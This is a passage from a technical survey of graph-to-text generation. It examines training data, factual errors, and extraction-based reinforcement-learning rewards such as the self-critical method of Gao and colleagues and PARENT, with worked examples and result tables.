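However, some additions remain. In one pair that Kim and colleagues present as properly generated, two triples record that the Los Angeles Lakers signed Dennis Hamilton and when, but the sentence adds that he was signed "as a free agent". In another, the triple records that Domenico Puccini studied under Giovanni Paisiello, but the text adds "for a time". These pairs scored 0.68 and 0.50, far above the threshold, so the filter would not remove others like them.

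Kim and colleagues compared five datasets by training a T5-large model on each and testing all the models on 1,000 human-written texts from GenWiki. The table shows the results for three of the datasets.

| Training data | Training pairs | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 35,000 | 35.97 | 0.44 |
| TEKGEN | 6.31 million | 39.25 | 0.30 |
| WikiOFGraph | 5.85 million | 45.85 | 0.46 |

Training on WikiOFGraph gave a much higher BLEU score than training on WebNLG. The gain in BLEURT, which puts more weight on meaning, was small even though WikiOFGraph has over 160 times as many pairs. Much of the BLEU gain may therefore come from learning to write like Wikipedia. On WikiOFGraph's own test set, training on WikiOFGraph gave a BLEU score of 69.27, compared with 21.91 for WebNLG. This test set favours WikiOFGraph even more, because the same language model wrote the triples for training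 and testing and often took relation names such as "studied under" directly from the sentence. Kim and colleagues checked their training pairs for omissions and additions but did not count these errors in the texts generated by the trained models.

Automatically built pairs are also useful for languages with few human-written ones. In *Multilingual Verbalisation of Knowledge Graphs*, Song, Soto Martinez and colleagues built such pairs for nine languages, including Breton, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

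### Better scores or fewer errors

Almost all of these gains are in similarity to reference texts, which is weak evidence of fewer factual errors. Priyanka and colleagues compared similarity scores with a language-model judge's faithfulness ratings, text by text. The correlations were only 0.06 to 0.36, whereas the similarity scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.92. *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hallucinations persist after extensive pre-training, even though scores on the usual metrics are almost perfect.

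The human ratings from the 2020 challenge are more direct evidence. Sobrevilla Cabezudo and Pardo list the results for several systems with similar scores, including their own. The raters judged coverage, relevance and correctness from 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU | Coverage | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (Sobrevilla Cabezudo and Pardo) | 32.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 76.7 |
| Montella and colleagues | 38.2 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
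| Polytechnic University of Catalonia | 39.1 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 74.4 |

The system with the lowest BLEU score did best on all three factual criteria, and the organisers' significance test placed it in a higher group than the other two each time. Both of the others had trained on additional pairs made from Wikipedia, but this does not prove that the pairs caused errors, because BART had much larger general pre-training. The figures may also date from before the organisers removed careless annotators' ratings.

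Montella and colleagues report that their system did about as well as other teams' systems on seen categories but consistently ranked lower on unseen entities and categories. They say they submitted the model with both kinds of pre-training because its texts were more fluent and combined facts better. But the official scores for each part of the test set match the model pre-trained on triples alone, so it is uncertain which model's texts the raters saw. Faille and colleagues confirmed many invented entities in the texts from this entry, which is called ORANGE. No one has published a count for the same transformer without pre-training, so the invented entities cannot be attributed to the incomplete triples.

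Kasner and Dušek found factual errors in 12 of the 50 English texts they read from their own system, even though its English output was rated in the top group for relevance and correctness and in the second for coverage. Most of the errors involved categories not seen in training, where the model used what it had learned about similar ones. It described films and musical works as "written" or "published", as if they were books. It also reversed relations, writing "follows" for "is followed by", and gave Istanbul as a person's birthplace when the triples listed it only as a residence.

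Li and colleagues got much worse results on Russian with the same pre-trained model. They read 131 texts on which two versions of their system agreed. For inputs of up to three triples, 46 of 70 texts were correct, but for four to seven triples only 9 of 61 were. Omissions and additions were major problems and often occurred together. Kasner and Dušek found factual errors in only 9 of 50 Russian texts from their own mBART. Stricter reading probably explains part of the difference, since Li and colleagues also considered the quality of the Russian, while Kasner and Dušek relied on one author's limited Russian and some machine translation.

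Li and colleagues describe T5's English output as almost flawless, but they checked only the development set, which has no unseen categories. Priyanka and colleagues tested a T5-large on the whole 2017 test set, half of which comes from unseen categories, and their two automatic judges flagged unfaithful content in 12% and 17.5% of its texts.

Li and colleagues also searched the training data for causes of the Russian omissions. One input gave the location, architect and completion date of 3Arena, a concert venue in Dublin. The model left out Dublin, although 69 training inputs contain both the venue and the city. In another case, the model named the architect when the input had two triples but not when it also included the completion date. The model correctly mentioned squid as an ingredient of the Spanish dish arròs negre in one text, although that fact occurs only four times in the training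 data, but left it out when the input also named the dish's region.

How often a fact occurs in training therefore does not determine whether the model expresses it. The combination of facts seems to matter too. Given one input of five triples, the model replaced an entity's name with another name that had occurred in training only in texts about five triples. Li and colleagues doubt that adding data alone would solve such problems, and warn that it could bias the model more towards the wrong text. Additional pairs might still help if they showed the same facts in many combinations, but neither Montella and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues designed their corpora to do this.

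## Rewarding the facts that can be extracted from the text

An extraction reward adds a comparison of the finished text with the triples, which the training objective otherwise lacks, however many training pairs are added. During training, the model generates complete texts, an extractor lists the facts in them, and the training method raises the probability of texts with more correct facts. A 2018 study used such rewards for basketball summaries, and Gao and colleagues applied the idea to RDF-to-text generation in 2021.

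### Rewards for single words

In *Incorporating Consistency Verification into Neural Data-to-Document Generation*, Nie, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM encoder-decoder with a copy mechanism to summarise basketball games. They took the game tables and the extractor design from Wiseman and colleagues, who had used their extractor only to score finished summaries. The extractor should return (Victor Oladipo, points, 24) from "Victor Oladipo scored 24 points".

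The fidelity reward scores each word that belongs to an extracted fact. If the extractor finds the facts r₁ to r_M in a summary and x is the set of facts in the table, the word at position t receives

$$R^F(\hat y_t) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl[\,t \in \text{name or number of } r_i\,\bigr]\,\bigl([\,r_i \in x\,] - b\bigr)$$

where square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 if not. Nie and colleagues set β to 1.5 and b to 2/3. A correct fact thus adds 0.5 to each word of its name and number, while a wrong fact subtracts 1. If the table gives Oladipo 24 points and the summary has 28, then "Victor", "Oladipo" and "28" each lose 1. A fact with probability q of being correct earns 1.5q − 1 on average, which is positive only if q is above two thirds. The reward therefore discourages the model from including facts that it often gets wrong.

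The content reward has the same form but compares the extracted facts with those in the human-written summary. When a table contains several hundred facts, this reward encourages the model to select the ones a journalist would report. It is unnecessary in RDF-to-text generation because the text should express every triple.

Nie and colleagues first trained the model with cross-entropy loss and then continued training with the rewards. They also tried a weaker extractor, with 46% precision and 32% recall on human-written summaries, compared with 95% and 75% for the strong one. The table gives results on the test set.

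| Reward | Extractor used for the reward | Precision of facts | Supported facts per summary | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75.4% | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| Fidelity | strong | 77.6% | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| Content | strong | 76.2% | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Both | strong | 81.1% | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Fidelity | weak | 73.6% | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| Content | weak | 72.9% | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Both | weak | 77.8% | 22.7 | 14.9 |

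With both rewards and the strong extractor, the share of unsupported facts fell from 24.6% to 18.9%, and the summaries contained as many correct facts as before. However, precision was measured with the same kind of extractor that produced the reward, so part of the gain could come from wording that suits the extractor. The researchers report no human ratings that could rule this out. The last row of the table is somewhat better evidence, because the reward there came from a different extractor and precision still rose by 2.4 points.

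Either reward from the weak extractor, used alone, made the summaries less accurate than no reward did. With the fidelity reward, they also lost more than a quarter of their correct facts. This is as expected from the formula, because if only 46% of the facts extracted from even a perfect text are right, the average reward for including a fact is about −0.3, and the model learns to avoid names and numbers. It is unclear why combining the two weak rewards had the opposite effect.

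### Two graph encoders and an extractor

Gao and colleagues give one reward to the whole text instead of rewarding its words separately. They added this reward to a verbaliser with two graph encoders. Gao, Wu and colleagues had published an earlier version of the verbaliser, without any reward, in *RDF-to-Text Generation with Graph-augmented Structural Neural Encoders* (2020).

One encoder is a graph convolutional network that treats relations as nodes, like the one by Marcheggiani and Perez-Beltrachini. It has only two layers, so the vector of each node covers at most one or two triples. The other encoder follows longer chains. It finds the shortest paths from entities with no incoming arrow to those with no outgoing arrow, and an LSTM reads each path in both directions. The Shepard graph has two such paths:

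- Alan Shepard → timeInSpace → 130170 minutes
- Alan Shepard → birthPlace → New Hampshire → bird → purple finch

An LSTM decoder attends to each encoder separately, and a learned gate sets the encoders' relative weights at every step. Only the verbaliser's word vectors were pre-trained. Gao and colleagues masked entities on WebNLG but not on DART.

The extractor is a Set Prediction Network, from *Joint Entity and Relation Extraction with Set Prediction Networks* (2020). Gao and colleagues trained it on the same dataset as the verbaliser. BERT, a pre-trained transformer, first encodes the text. A second network then fills a fixed number of slots, which exceeds the number of triples a sentence normally has. For each slot, it predicts a relation, or none, and where the subject and the object begin and end in the text. During training, an algorithm pairs the predicted triples with the true ones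 for the best overall match and computes the loss on these pairs. The extractor is therefore not penalised for listing the right triples in a different order.

The Set Prediction Network reached an F1 score of 93.4% on human-written WebNLG sentences. The best system in the 2020 WebNLG challenge reached 68.6% under the strictest rule, but the two tests are hardly comparable. The Set Prediction Network had to choose among 246 known relations, and an entity counted as correct if its last word was right, so "130170 minutes" would match "130 minutes".

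For each training example, the reward takes four steps to compute:

1. The verbaliser generates one text by sampling.
2. It generates a second text by greedy decoding.
3. The extractor lists the triples in both texts.
4. The reward of each text is the number of extracted triples that are correct, and the difference between the two rewards determines how training changes the model.

### From a count to a gradient

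Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A count of triples does not provide this information. A small change in the weights shifts the probabilities of tokens slightly, but the text itself either stays the same or changes abruptly, and so does the count. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by working with the average reward over all texts that the model might generate. If p(Y) is the probability of text Y and R(Y) is its reward, the loss is

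$$L = -\sum_Y p(Y)\,R(Y)$$

The reward of any given text is fixed, so only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\sum_Y R(Y)\,\nabla p(Y) = -\sum_Y p(Y)\,R(Y)\,\nabla \log p(Y)$$

The last expression is an average over texts drawn from the model, so a single sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of it, and the extractor can be any program that returns a number. This method is called REINFORCE.

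The estimate is very noisy, however. A count is never negative, so every sampled text with at least one correct triple becomes more probable, even if it is worse than what the model usually generates. The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed number b, the baseline, from the reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show why this does not distort the average. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

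$$\sum_Y p(Y)\,b\,\nabla \log p(Y) = b\,\nabla \sum_Y p(Y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model can generate only two texts about Shepard. One expresses all three triples and has a probability of 0.3, while the other omits the time in space and has a probability of 0.7. The table shows how strongly one sample pushes up the log-odds of the complete text over the incomplete one.

| Sampled text | Probability | Push without baseline | Push with a baseline of 2 |
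|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (reward 3) | 0.3 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Incomplete (reward 2) | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.21 | +0.21 |

The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it reduces the variance of the updates by a factor of about 15. Without it, seven out of ten samples move the model in the wrong direction.

Self-critical sequence training uses the reward of the model's own greedy text Ŷ as the baseline. This is allowed because Ŷ does not depend on the sampled text Yˢ. The loss for one example is then

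$$L_{rl} = -\bigl(R(Y^s) - R(\hat Y)\bigr)\sum_t \log P(y^s_t \mid S,\, y^s_{1:t-1})$$

where S is the set of input triples. The difference in brackets is called the advantage. If it is positive, lowering the loss makes the sampled text more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. Rennie and colleagues developed the method for describing images, with a reward that measured similarity to human-written captions. It raised the best score on a public benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. They preferred the greedy text to a baseline predicted by a second network, partly because the model then has to improve on the very output that users would see. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, later reported better results with a different baseline at no extra cost.

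The equation in Gao and colleagues' paper differs from this standard form. It has neither the minus sign nor the logarithm:

$$L_{rl} = \bigl(R(Y^s) - R(\hat Y)\bigr)\sum_t P(y^s_t \mid S,\, y^s_{1:t-1})$$

Minimising this expression would make a sampled text less probable whenever it expressed more triples than the greedy one, so the model would learn to omit facts. The expression is very likely a misprint. Both *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) and *Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-to-Sequence Model for Natural Question Generation* (2019) give the standard form, and Lingfei Wu is an author of both the 2019 paper and the one containing this expression. Gao and colleagues link to a page for *RDF-to-Text Generation with Graph-augmented Structural Neural Encoders*, but its instructions cover only the 2020 system and mention neither an extractor nor a reward, so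 the public code does not settle the matter.

The final loss combines the reward with the ordinary cross-entropy loss L_g:

$$L = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma)L_g, \qquad \gamma = 0.3$$

The cross-entropy loss is included to keep the text readable, because a count of triples does not measure grammar. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) gives human ratings for the summariser in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, whose reward was word overlap with a human-written summary. Its average readability was 6.76 with cross-entropy alone, 4.18 with the reward alone and 7.04 with both.

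In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the cross-entropy loss L_g is an average over tokens, whereas L_rl is a sum, so a γ of 0.3 does not give the reward 30% of the influence. For a text of 22 tokens and an advantage of 1, the weight is 0.3 for each sampled token and 0.7/22, or about 0.03, for each reference token. When the advantage is 0, only L_g has any effect.

### The Shepard text as an example

Gao and colleagues illustrate the reward with a text their model generated: "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, where the purple finch is the bird." The extractor returned two correct triples, for the birthplace and the bird, so the reward is 2. The table shows what the model would learn from four possible samples if this were the greedy text and the extractor made no mistakes.

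| Sampled text | Reward | Advantage | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, where the purple finch is the bird, and spent 130170 minutes in space." | 3 | +1 | more probable |
| "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, the home of the purple finch." | 2 | 0 | none |
| "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire and spent 130170 minutes in space." | 2 | 0 | none |
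| "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire." | 1 | −1 | less probable |

The advantage of 1 applies equally to all tokens in the complete sample, including those it shares with the greedy text, but training changes their scores by different amounts. In the formula of Rennie and colleagues, a sampled token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If "Hampshire" already has a probability of 0.99 after "New", its score barely changes. The largest change comes after "bird", where the two texts diverge. If the model gave the full stop a probability of 0.8 there and the comma 0.2, the comma's score rises in proportion to 0.8 and the full stop's falls by the same amount, which makes the model more likely to continue the sentence.

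The reward corrects the model in a way that cross-entropy does not, by favouring any sampled continuation that adds a correct fact, no matter how few references contain it.

The third sample includes the time in space, which the greedy text omits, but it also drops the purple finch. The reward counts triples regardless of which ones they are, so the two texts score the same and the model learns nothing from the sample. Equal scores are harmless when both texts are complete, but here the difference between the texts would have been useful to learn from.

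The extractor's mistakes also change the signal. If it missed the time in space in the complete sample, the advantage would fall to 0. If it missed the bird in the greedy text but found it in "the home of the purple finch", training would make the second sample more probable merely because of its wording.

### What the reward changed

Gao and colleagues compared the same pair of encoders with and without the reward. The table gives their BLEU scores.

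| Test data | Without reward | With reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG 2017, all | 43.62 | 44.00 | +0.38 |
| WebNLG 2017, seen categories | 57.96 | 57.79 | −0.17 |
| WebNLG 2017, unseen categories | 24.70 | 26.55 | +1.85 |
| WebNLG 2017, one to three triples | 47.10 | 48.20 | +1.10 |
| WebNLG 2017, four to seven triples | 40.62 | 40.45 | −0.17 |
| DART, all | 39.70 | 39.87 | +0.17 |
| DART, one to three triples | 34.50 | 34.75 | +0.25 |
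| DART, four to seven triples | 37.07 | 37.15 | +0.08 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimate that a machine-translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of revealing a true difference of one BLEU point. WebNLG's test set is about that size, and the overall gain is 0.38. Gao and colleagues' tables give one score per model, with no significance tests and no spread across training runs. That spread can be considerable, and was at least 0.9 points for the LSTM of Marcheggiani and Perez-Beltrachini.

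The gain on unseen categories is larger, but the convolutional encoder alone, without the path encoder or the reward, scored 26.82 there. Adding the path encoder lowered this to 24.70, and adding the reward raised it to 26.55. The reward may have offset some of the loss caused by the path encoder, or the three scores may differ only through ordinary variation. The other word-matching scores are too mixed to show which explanation is right. METEOR rose from 0.23 to 0.26 on unseen categories, but the translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a text into its reference, got worse by 0.01 on both halves of the test.

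BLEU is a poor measure of factual accuracy, so a small change in BLEU does not prove that the reward failed. Even when *Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-to-Sequence Model for Natural Question Generation* included BLEU in the reward, the reward raised BLEU by only about half a point or less.

In one example from WebNLG, the model with the reward correctly placed Carroll County to the southeast of Adams County instead of the southwest. In another, it no longer gave the elevation of Antioch, California, as its area. The reward is well suited to such short inputs. When there is only one triple, the reward is 1 if the text expresses it and 0 if not, so it is clear which fact the signal concerns. However, Gao and colleagues chose these examples, and they do not report how many errors the reward corrected or introduced overall.

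Their only automatic test of faithfulness uses FEQA, the question-based measure for summaries, with the triples in place of the source document.

| Input triples | FEQA without reward | FEQA with reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.558 | +0.041 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.503 | +0.021 |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.422 | +0.013 |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.355 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 0.326 | 0.323 | −0.003 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the number of triples grows and disappears at four. This pattern is better evidence of a real effect than any single difference in the table, and it agrees with the BLEU scores for small and large inputs on WebNLG. FEQA is also independent of the extractor, so the model cannot have raised its FEQA score just by writing text that the extractor processes easily.

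But FEQA is an imperfect test of this reward because it measures only precision, while the reward counts how many input triples the text expresses, which is a form of recall. The reward could therefore have removed many omissions without raising the FEQA score. A list of triples is also an unusual source for a question-answering model, which may partly explain why the scores fall so steeply for longer inputs, with or without the reward.

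### Why longer inputs did not benefit

Gao and colleagues blame the extractor, arguing that it struggles to find all the triples in a text that contains many, and that its mistakes then carry over into the training of the verbaliser. They did not measure this on their own model's output, but *Joint Entity and Relation Extraction with Set Prediction Networks* gives the extractor's accuracy on human-written WebNLG sentences of different sizes.

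| Triples in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor's F1 score | 89.5% | 91.3% | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.8% |

The reward helped most on sentences with a single triple, where the extractor did worst. So on human-written text, the extractor does not get worse at finding individual triples as their number grows.

The explanation could still be partly right, because the reward depends on the count for the whole text. The extractor's recall on WebNLG was 93.6%. If its mistakes are independent, it misses at least one triple in 6% of complete texts with one triple, 18% with three and 37% with seven. The count therefore becomes less reliable as the number of triples grows, even if the accuracy per triple stays the same. Generated texts may also be harder for the extractor to process than human-written ones, especially long texts with garbled sentences.

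Another likely cause, which even a perfect extractor would not remove, is that the verbaliser receives a single reward for the whole text. The longer the text, the less information this reward gives about any one fact. Suppose a sample expresses two facts that the greedy text omits but leaves out one that the greedy text includes. Its advantage is +1, so training makes the whole sample more probable, including the new omission. The word-level rewards of Nie and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because a wrong number in the text lowers the reward only for the words of that fact, but they cannot penalise an omission in this way, since an omitted fact has no words.

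Gao and colleagues' longest example fits this account. The input has seven triples, four about Turkey and three about the Atatürk monument in Izmir. Without the reward, the model expressed four of the seven and also wrote that the monument "is ahmet davutoglu". With the reward, it expressed five and made no false statement. It added the monument's material and inauguration date but dropped Turkey's leader, whom the first text had named correctly. Both texts omitted the country's largest city. The reward does not favor a text that keeps the leader and drops the date over one that does the opposite.

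### Human ratings that predate the reward

Gao and colleagues also had three people rate 200 texts from 1 to 5. A quarter of the texts were human-written references, and the rest came from three models.

| Source of the texts | Grammar | Informativity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 4.46 | 4.82 | 4.65 |
| Path encoder only | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.27 |
| Convolutional encoder only | 4.21 | 3.98 | 4.44 |
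| Full model | 4.55 | 4.24 | 4.57 |

Informativity is how well a text covers the input triples, and faithfulness is how accurate its entities and relations are. The full model rates best of the three models on all criteria, but the comparison does not include a model that combines the two encoders without the reward. Even if the full model had been trained with the reward, its lead could come entirely from combining the encoders.

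All twelve numbers also appear in the 2020 paper by Gao and colleagues, where the last column is headed "Conciseness" and the full model has no reward. Both papers describe that column in nearly the same way. The ratings are therefore for the earlier system and cannot be evidence for the reward. A new study of the same size might not have been enough either, because 50 texts per model can reliably show only a fairly large effect. Card and colleagues find that the most typical design for human ratings has too little statistical power to detect small differences between models.

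The experiments also don't show whether the reward would help a stronger verbaliser. On the full WebNLG 2017 test set, Gao and colleagues' model scored almost 16 BLEU points lower than Ribeiro and colleagues' fine-tuned T5-large, which was trained without a reward. A stronger model would more often express every triple in both the sampled and the greedy text, which would make the advantage 0. The remaining signal would come mainly from long or unfamiliar inputs and from the extractor's mistakes.

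## What the reward leaves unpunished, and how other rewards compare

The case for an extraction reward of the kind that Gao and colleagues used rests on three premises:

1. The extractor finds the triples that a text expresses, and no others.
2. A text with more correct triples is more faithful.
3. Training a model to raise the count does not damage its texts in other ways, for example in grammar.

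The first is doubtful if the extractor was trained on the same data as the verbaliser. The second is false for texts that add facts, and the third depends on the reward's weight in training.

### An extractor that already knows the answers

Gao and colleagues trained their extractor on the same pairs of triples and text as their verbaliser, so during reinforcement learning it processes new texts about facts it has already learned. One model, trained without the reward, wrote that Antioch, California, "is located at 13.0". In the triple, 13.0 is the city's elevation, but the text does not say so. If 13.0 occurs with Antioch in the training data only as an elevation, the extractor can infer the triple from the name and the number alone. The text would then earn the same credit as "13.0 metres above sea level". Similarly, "Alan Shepard died in New Hampshire" could earn credit for a triple that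 gives New Hampshire as his birthplace.

Little in the extractor's training teaches it the difference, because nearly all the training texts are faithful. They include many sentences in which two entities have no relation, but hardly any that state the wrong relation. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained the FactSpotter classifier on deliberately mismatched triples and texts.

Entity masking could make this problem worse. The placeholder for New Hampshire would contain the word BIRTHPLACE, which would reveal the relation to the extractor whatever verb the text uses. A script may restore the names before the extractor processes the text, as in the Shepard example that Gao and colleagues print, and that would avoid the problem.

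In *ReGen*, Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5-large to extract triples from WebNLG texts. Under exact matching, its F1 score was 0.83 on seen categories but 0.58 on unseen ones. The model may be reciting facts from memory, but the gap could also arise because it cannot know DBpedia's name for a relation it has never seen. A direct test for recitation would be to change the verbs in human-written texts and count how often the extractor still returns the original triples.

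### Precision, recall and F1 as rewards

Even with a perfect extractor, the count would measure only recall. If the input triples S and the text's facts T have N facts in common, recall is N/|S|, precision is N/|T|, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{|S|+|T|}$$

The size of S is fixed for a given input, so the count N and recall rank texts about that input in the same order. Neither depends on how many unsupported facts the text contains. A model could write that Carroll County lies both southeast and southwest of Adams County and still receive full credit for the correct direction.

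In the table, the greedy text is again "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, where the purple finch is the bird." The invented facts are that Shepard walked on Mars and served in the Senate.

| Text | Count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy text (birthplace and bird) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Greedy text plus Mars | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All three triples | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
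| All three triples plus Mars | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All three triples plus Mars and the Senate | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Birthplace only | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Self-critical training uses only the difference in reward between a sample and the greedy text. With the count as reward, adding Mars to the greedy text does not change its reward. All three texts with the time in space have an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the one with two inventions as strongly as the faithful one. The cross-entropy part of the loss still discourages inventions, because WebNLG's references rarely contain any, but the reward does not help.

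Precision alone has the opposite fault, since the text with only the birthplace scores as well as the complete one. F1 penalises both omissions and additions, so the faithful, complete text scores highest.

But F1 can still reinforce an invention. The complete text with Mars scores 0.86, which is more than the greedy text's 0.80. In general, adding one correct fact and k unsupported ones to a text raises F1 whenever

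$$k < \frac{|S|+|T|}{N} - 1$$

N is never larger than |T|, and it is smaller than |S| if a triple is missing. The right-hand side is then greater than 1, so adding a missing fact together with one invention always raises an incomplete text's score. Developers who consider additions worse than omissions could use F0.5, which gives precision more weight. With F0.5, the greedy text scores 0.91 and the complete text with Mars only 0.79.

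A reward based on F1 also requires an extractor that can extract invented facts. The extractor Gao and colleagues used can only output relations found in its training data. It might extract an invented date of birth, but it has no relation for walking on Mars, so the measured precision would stay at 1. The entailment model of Soto Martinez and colleagues predicts precision and recall without a list of relations and might be a better choice, although it has scored some badly garbled sentences too highly.

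Replacing the count with F1 also changes the scale of the reward. Supplying the last missing triple of a seven-triple input raises the count by 1 but F1 by only 0.08. An F1 reward would therefore need a larger weight in the loss, or cross-entropy would dominate on long inputs, where omissions are most common.

### How much weight a reward can have

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from a reward that compares word sequences instead of triples. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues, 2020) first tried a weight γ of 0.9987, taken from work on summarization. The reward scores rose, but the texts became much less fluent and BLEU fell to less than half the level of earlier models. The researchers then lowered γ to 0.9.

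The two values of γ, 0.9 and 0.9987, have very different effects even though they are close. In the loss, cross-entropy has weight 1 − γ, and the reward term is γ times the advantage. For an advantage of 0.05, the reward has a little under half the weight of cross-entropy at γ = 0.9, but almost forty times its weight at γ = 0.9987.

Gao and colleagues' experiments show no sign of such damage, but their γ of 0.3 cannot be compared with these values because their reward is a count.

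Dognin and colleagues dropped cross-entropy in the second phase of training, and T5's scores still rose. They used a very low learning rate, and a higher one made training collapse. Their rewards also measured overlap with a complete human-written text, so ungrammatical output would lower them. A count of triples does not protect against ungrammatical output, because a tolerant extractor could find the triples in a list of keywords.

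### PARENT

PARENT was the reward that Rebuffel and colleagues used. It compares sequences of one to four words in the generated text G, the reference text R and the data D:

- Precision is the share of the sequences in G that occur in R or D.
- Recall is the share of the sequences common to R and D that occur in G.
- Coverage is the share of the sequences in D that occur in G.

A weighted geometric mean combines recall and coverage, and the F-score then combines the result with precision:

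$$E_r = \text{recall}^{\lambda} \cdot \text{coverage}^{\,1-\lambda}$$

PARENT is meant for data whose references contain unsupported statements. Its recall excludes facts that occur only in the reference, so it doesn't penalize a model for omitting them. But its precision accepts words from the reference as well as from the data, so it doesn't penalize a model for copying those facts either.

Rebuffel and colleagues set λ to 1 in training, which removes coverage. They explain that most datasets require the writer to select facts and that coverage is slow to compute. This choice makes the reward less suitable for WebNLG, where texts should express every triple. If the reference omits a fact, the reward doesn't penalise the model for omitting it too.

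PARENT can also miss relation errors. Given the three Shepard triples, a system could output "The purple finch spent 130170 minutes in space." All eight words occur in the reference text, as do six of the seven two-word sequences, four of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences. But the output contains no correct triple, so a good extractor would count 0. Rebuffel and colleagues point out a similar weakness for basketball data, where "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high score if any player had scored 20.

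They tested the reward on WebNLG's seen categories and on WikiBIO, which pairs 728,321 Wikipedia infoboxes with the first sentences of their articles. About 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the infobox. They trained an LSTM and a transformer, both with a copy mechanism and no general pre-training. The table shows scores before and after training with the reward, with λ set to 0.5 for the evaluation.

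| Data and model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, LSTM | 54.9 → 63.2 | 73.2 → 74.5 | 69.9 → 70.7 | 69.7 → 71.3 |
| WebNLG, transformer | 53.5 → 57.1 | 75.2 → 75.1 | 64.2 → 66.7 | 67.4 → 69.0 |
| WikiBIO, LSTM | 42.8 → 44.2 | 78.7 → 80.0 | 45.2 → 46.6 | 55.1 → 56.7 |
| WikiBIO, transformer | 41.1 → 42.4 | 80.0 → 80.4 | 44.3 → 45.8 | 54.7 → 56.2 |

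All four F-scores rose significantly. On WebNLG, however, neither change in precision was significant, so there is no good evidence that the reward reduced additions on the RDF-to-text task. The LSTM gained over eight BLEU points on WebNLG but less than two points in F-score, so it may mainly have learned to write more like the references. The F-score also closely resembles the reward, so a rise is weak evidence that the texts contain fewer errors.

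On WikiBIO, the LSTM's texts became slightly longer with the reward, from 19.2 to 19.8 words on average, so its higher precision did not come from writing less. Before the reward, precision was 77.8 for texts of more than 30 words and 78.8 for shorter ones, and afterwards it was 80.0 for both.

Human raters judged 72.6% of the rewarded LSTM's WikiBIO texts factual, compared with 58.3% of those from an earlier system trained with a reward based on BLEU and word frequencies, and 32.1% of the references. They did not rate the LSTM without the reward, so these figures don't show how much the reward contributed.

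### Text overlap as a reward for T5

*ReGen* is the best test of self-critical training on a strong verbaliser. Dognin and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on WebNLG 2020 with cross-entropy and then with rewards that measure similarity to the reference text. They tried two versions of BLEU, METEOR, and chrF++, which compares sequences of characters as well as words. METEOR worked best, even for raising BLEU:

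| WebNLG 2020, T5-large | Cross-entropy only | METEOR as reward |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, best model | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| BLEU, average of three runs | 54.3 | 55.3 |
| METEOR, average of three runs | 0.416 | 0.422 |
| BLEU, seen categories | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| BLEU, unseen categories | 48.8 | 49.1 |

The gain of one BLEU point is modest given a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs, but METEOR and chrF++ rose by more than their spread. A smaller version of T5 gained 0.9 BLEU points when the reward phase began after five passes through the data, but only 0.3 when it began after eleven, from the best model. Dognin and colleagues suspect that a longer-trained model is harder to steer. This fits the concern that a stronger verbaliser more often produces sampled and greedy texts with equal rewards, although such small differences in BLEU could be due to chance.

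These scores don't measure whether T5 made fewer factual errors. An overlap reward can favour an unfaithful text. If the greedy text were a faithful paraphrase, training could reinforce a sample that says Shepard was "buried" in New Hampshire, because its wording is closer to the reference than the paraphrase is.

The risk is greater on TEKGEN, where the same method raised BLEU from 24.1 to 26.2. Many TEKGEN references contain facts missing from the triples, so a model can match the references more closely by adding such facts.

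Dognin and colleagues used F1 over triples as a reward to train the extractor, not the verbaliser. On WebNLG, the extractor's F1 under exact matching fell from 0.723 to 0.720. They suggest that exact matching may be too rigid, because a nearly correct triple receives no reward. A verbaliser reward based on exact matching could have a similar problem.

### Factual rewards for general language models

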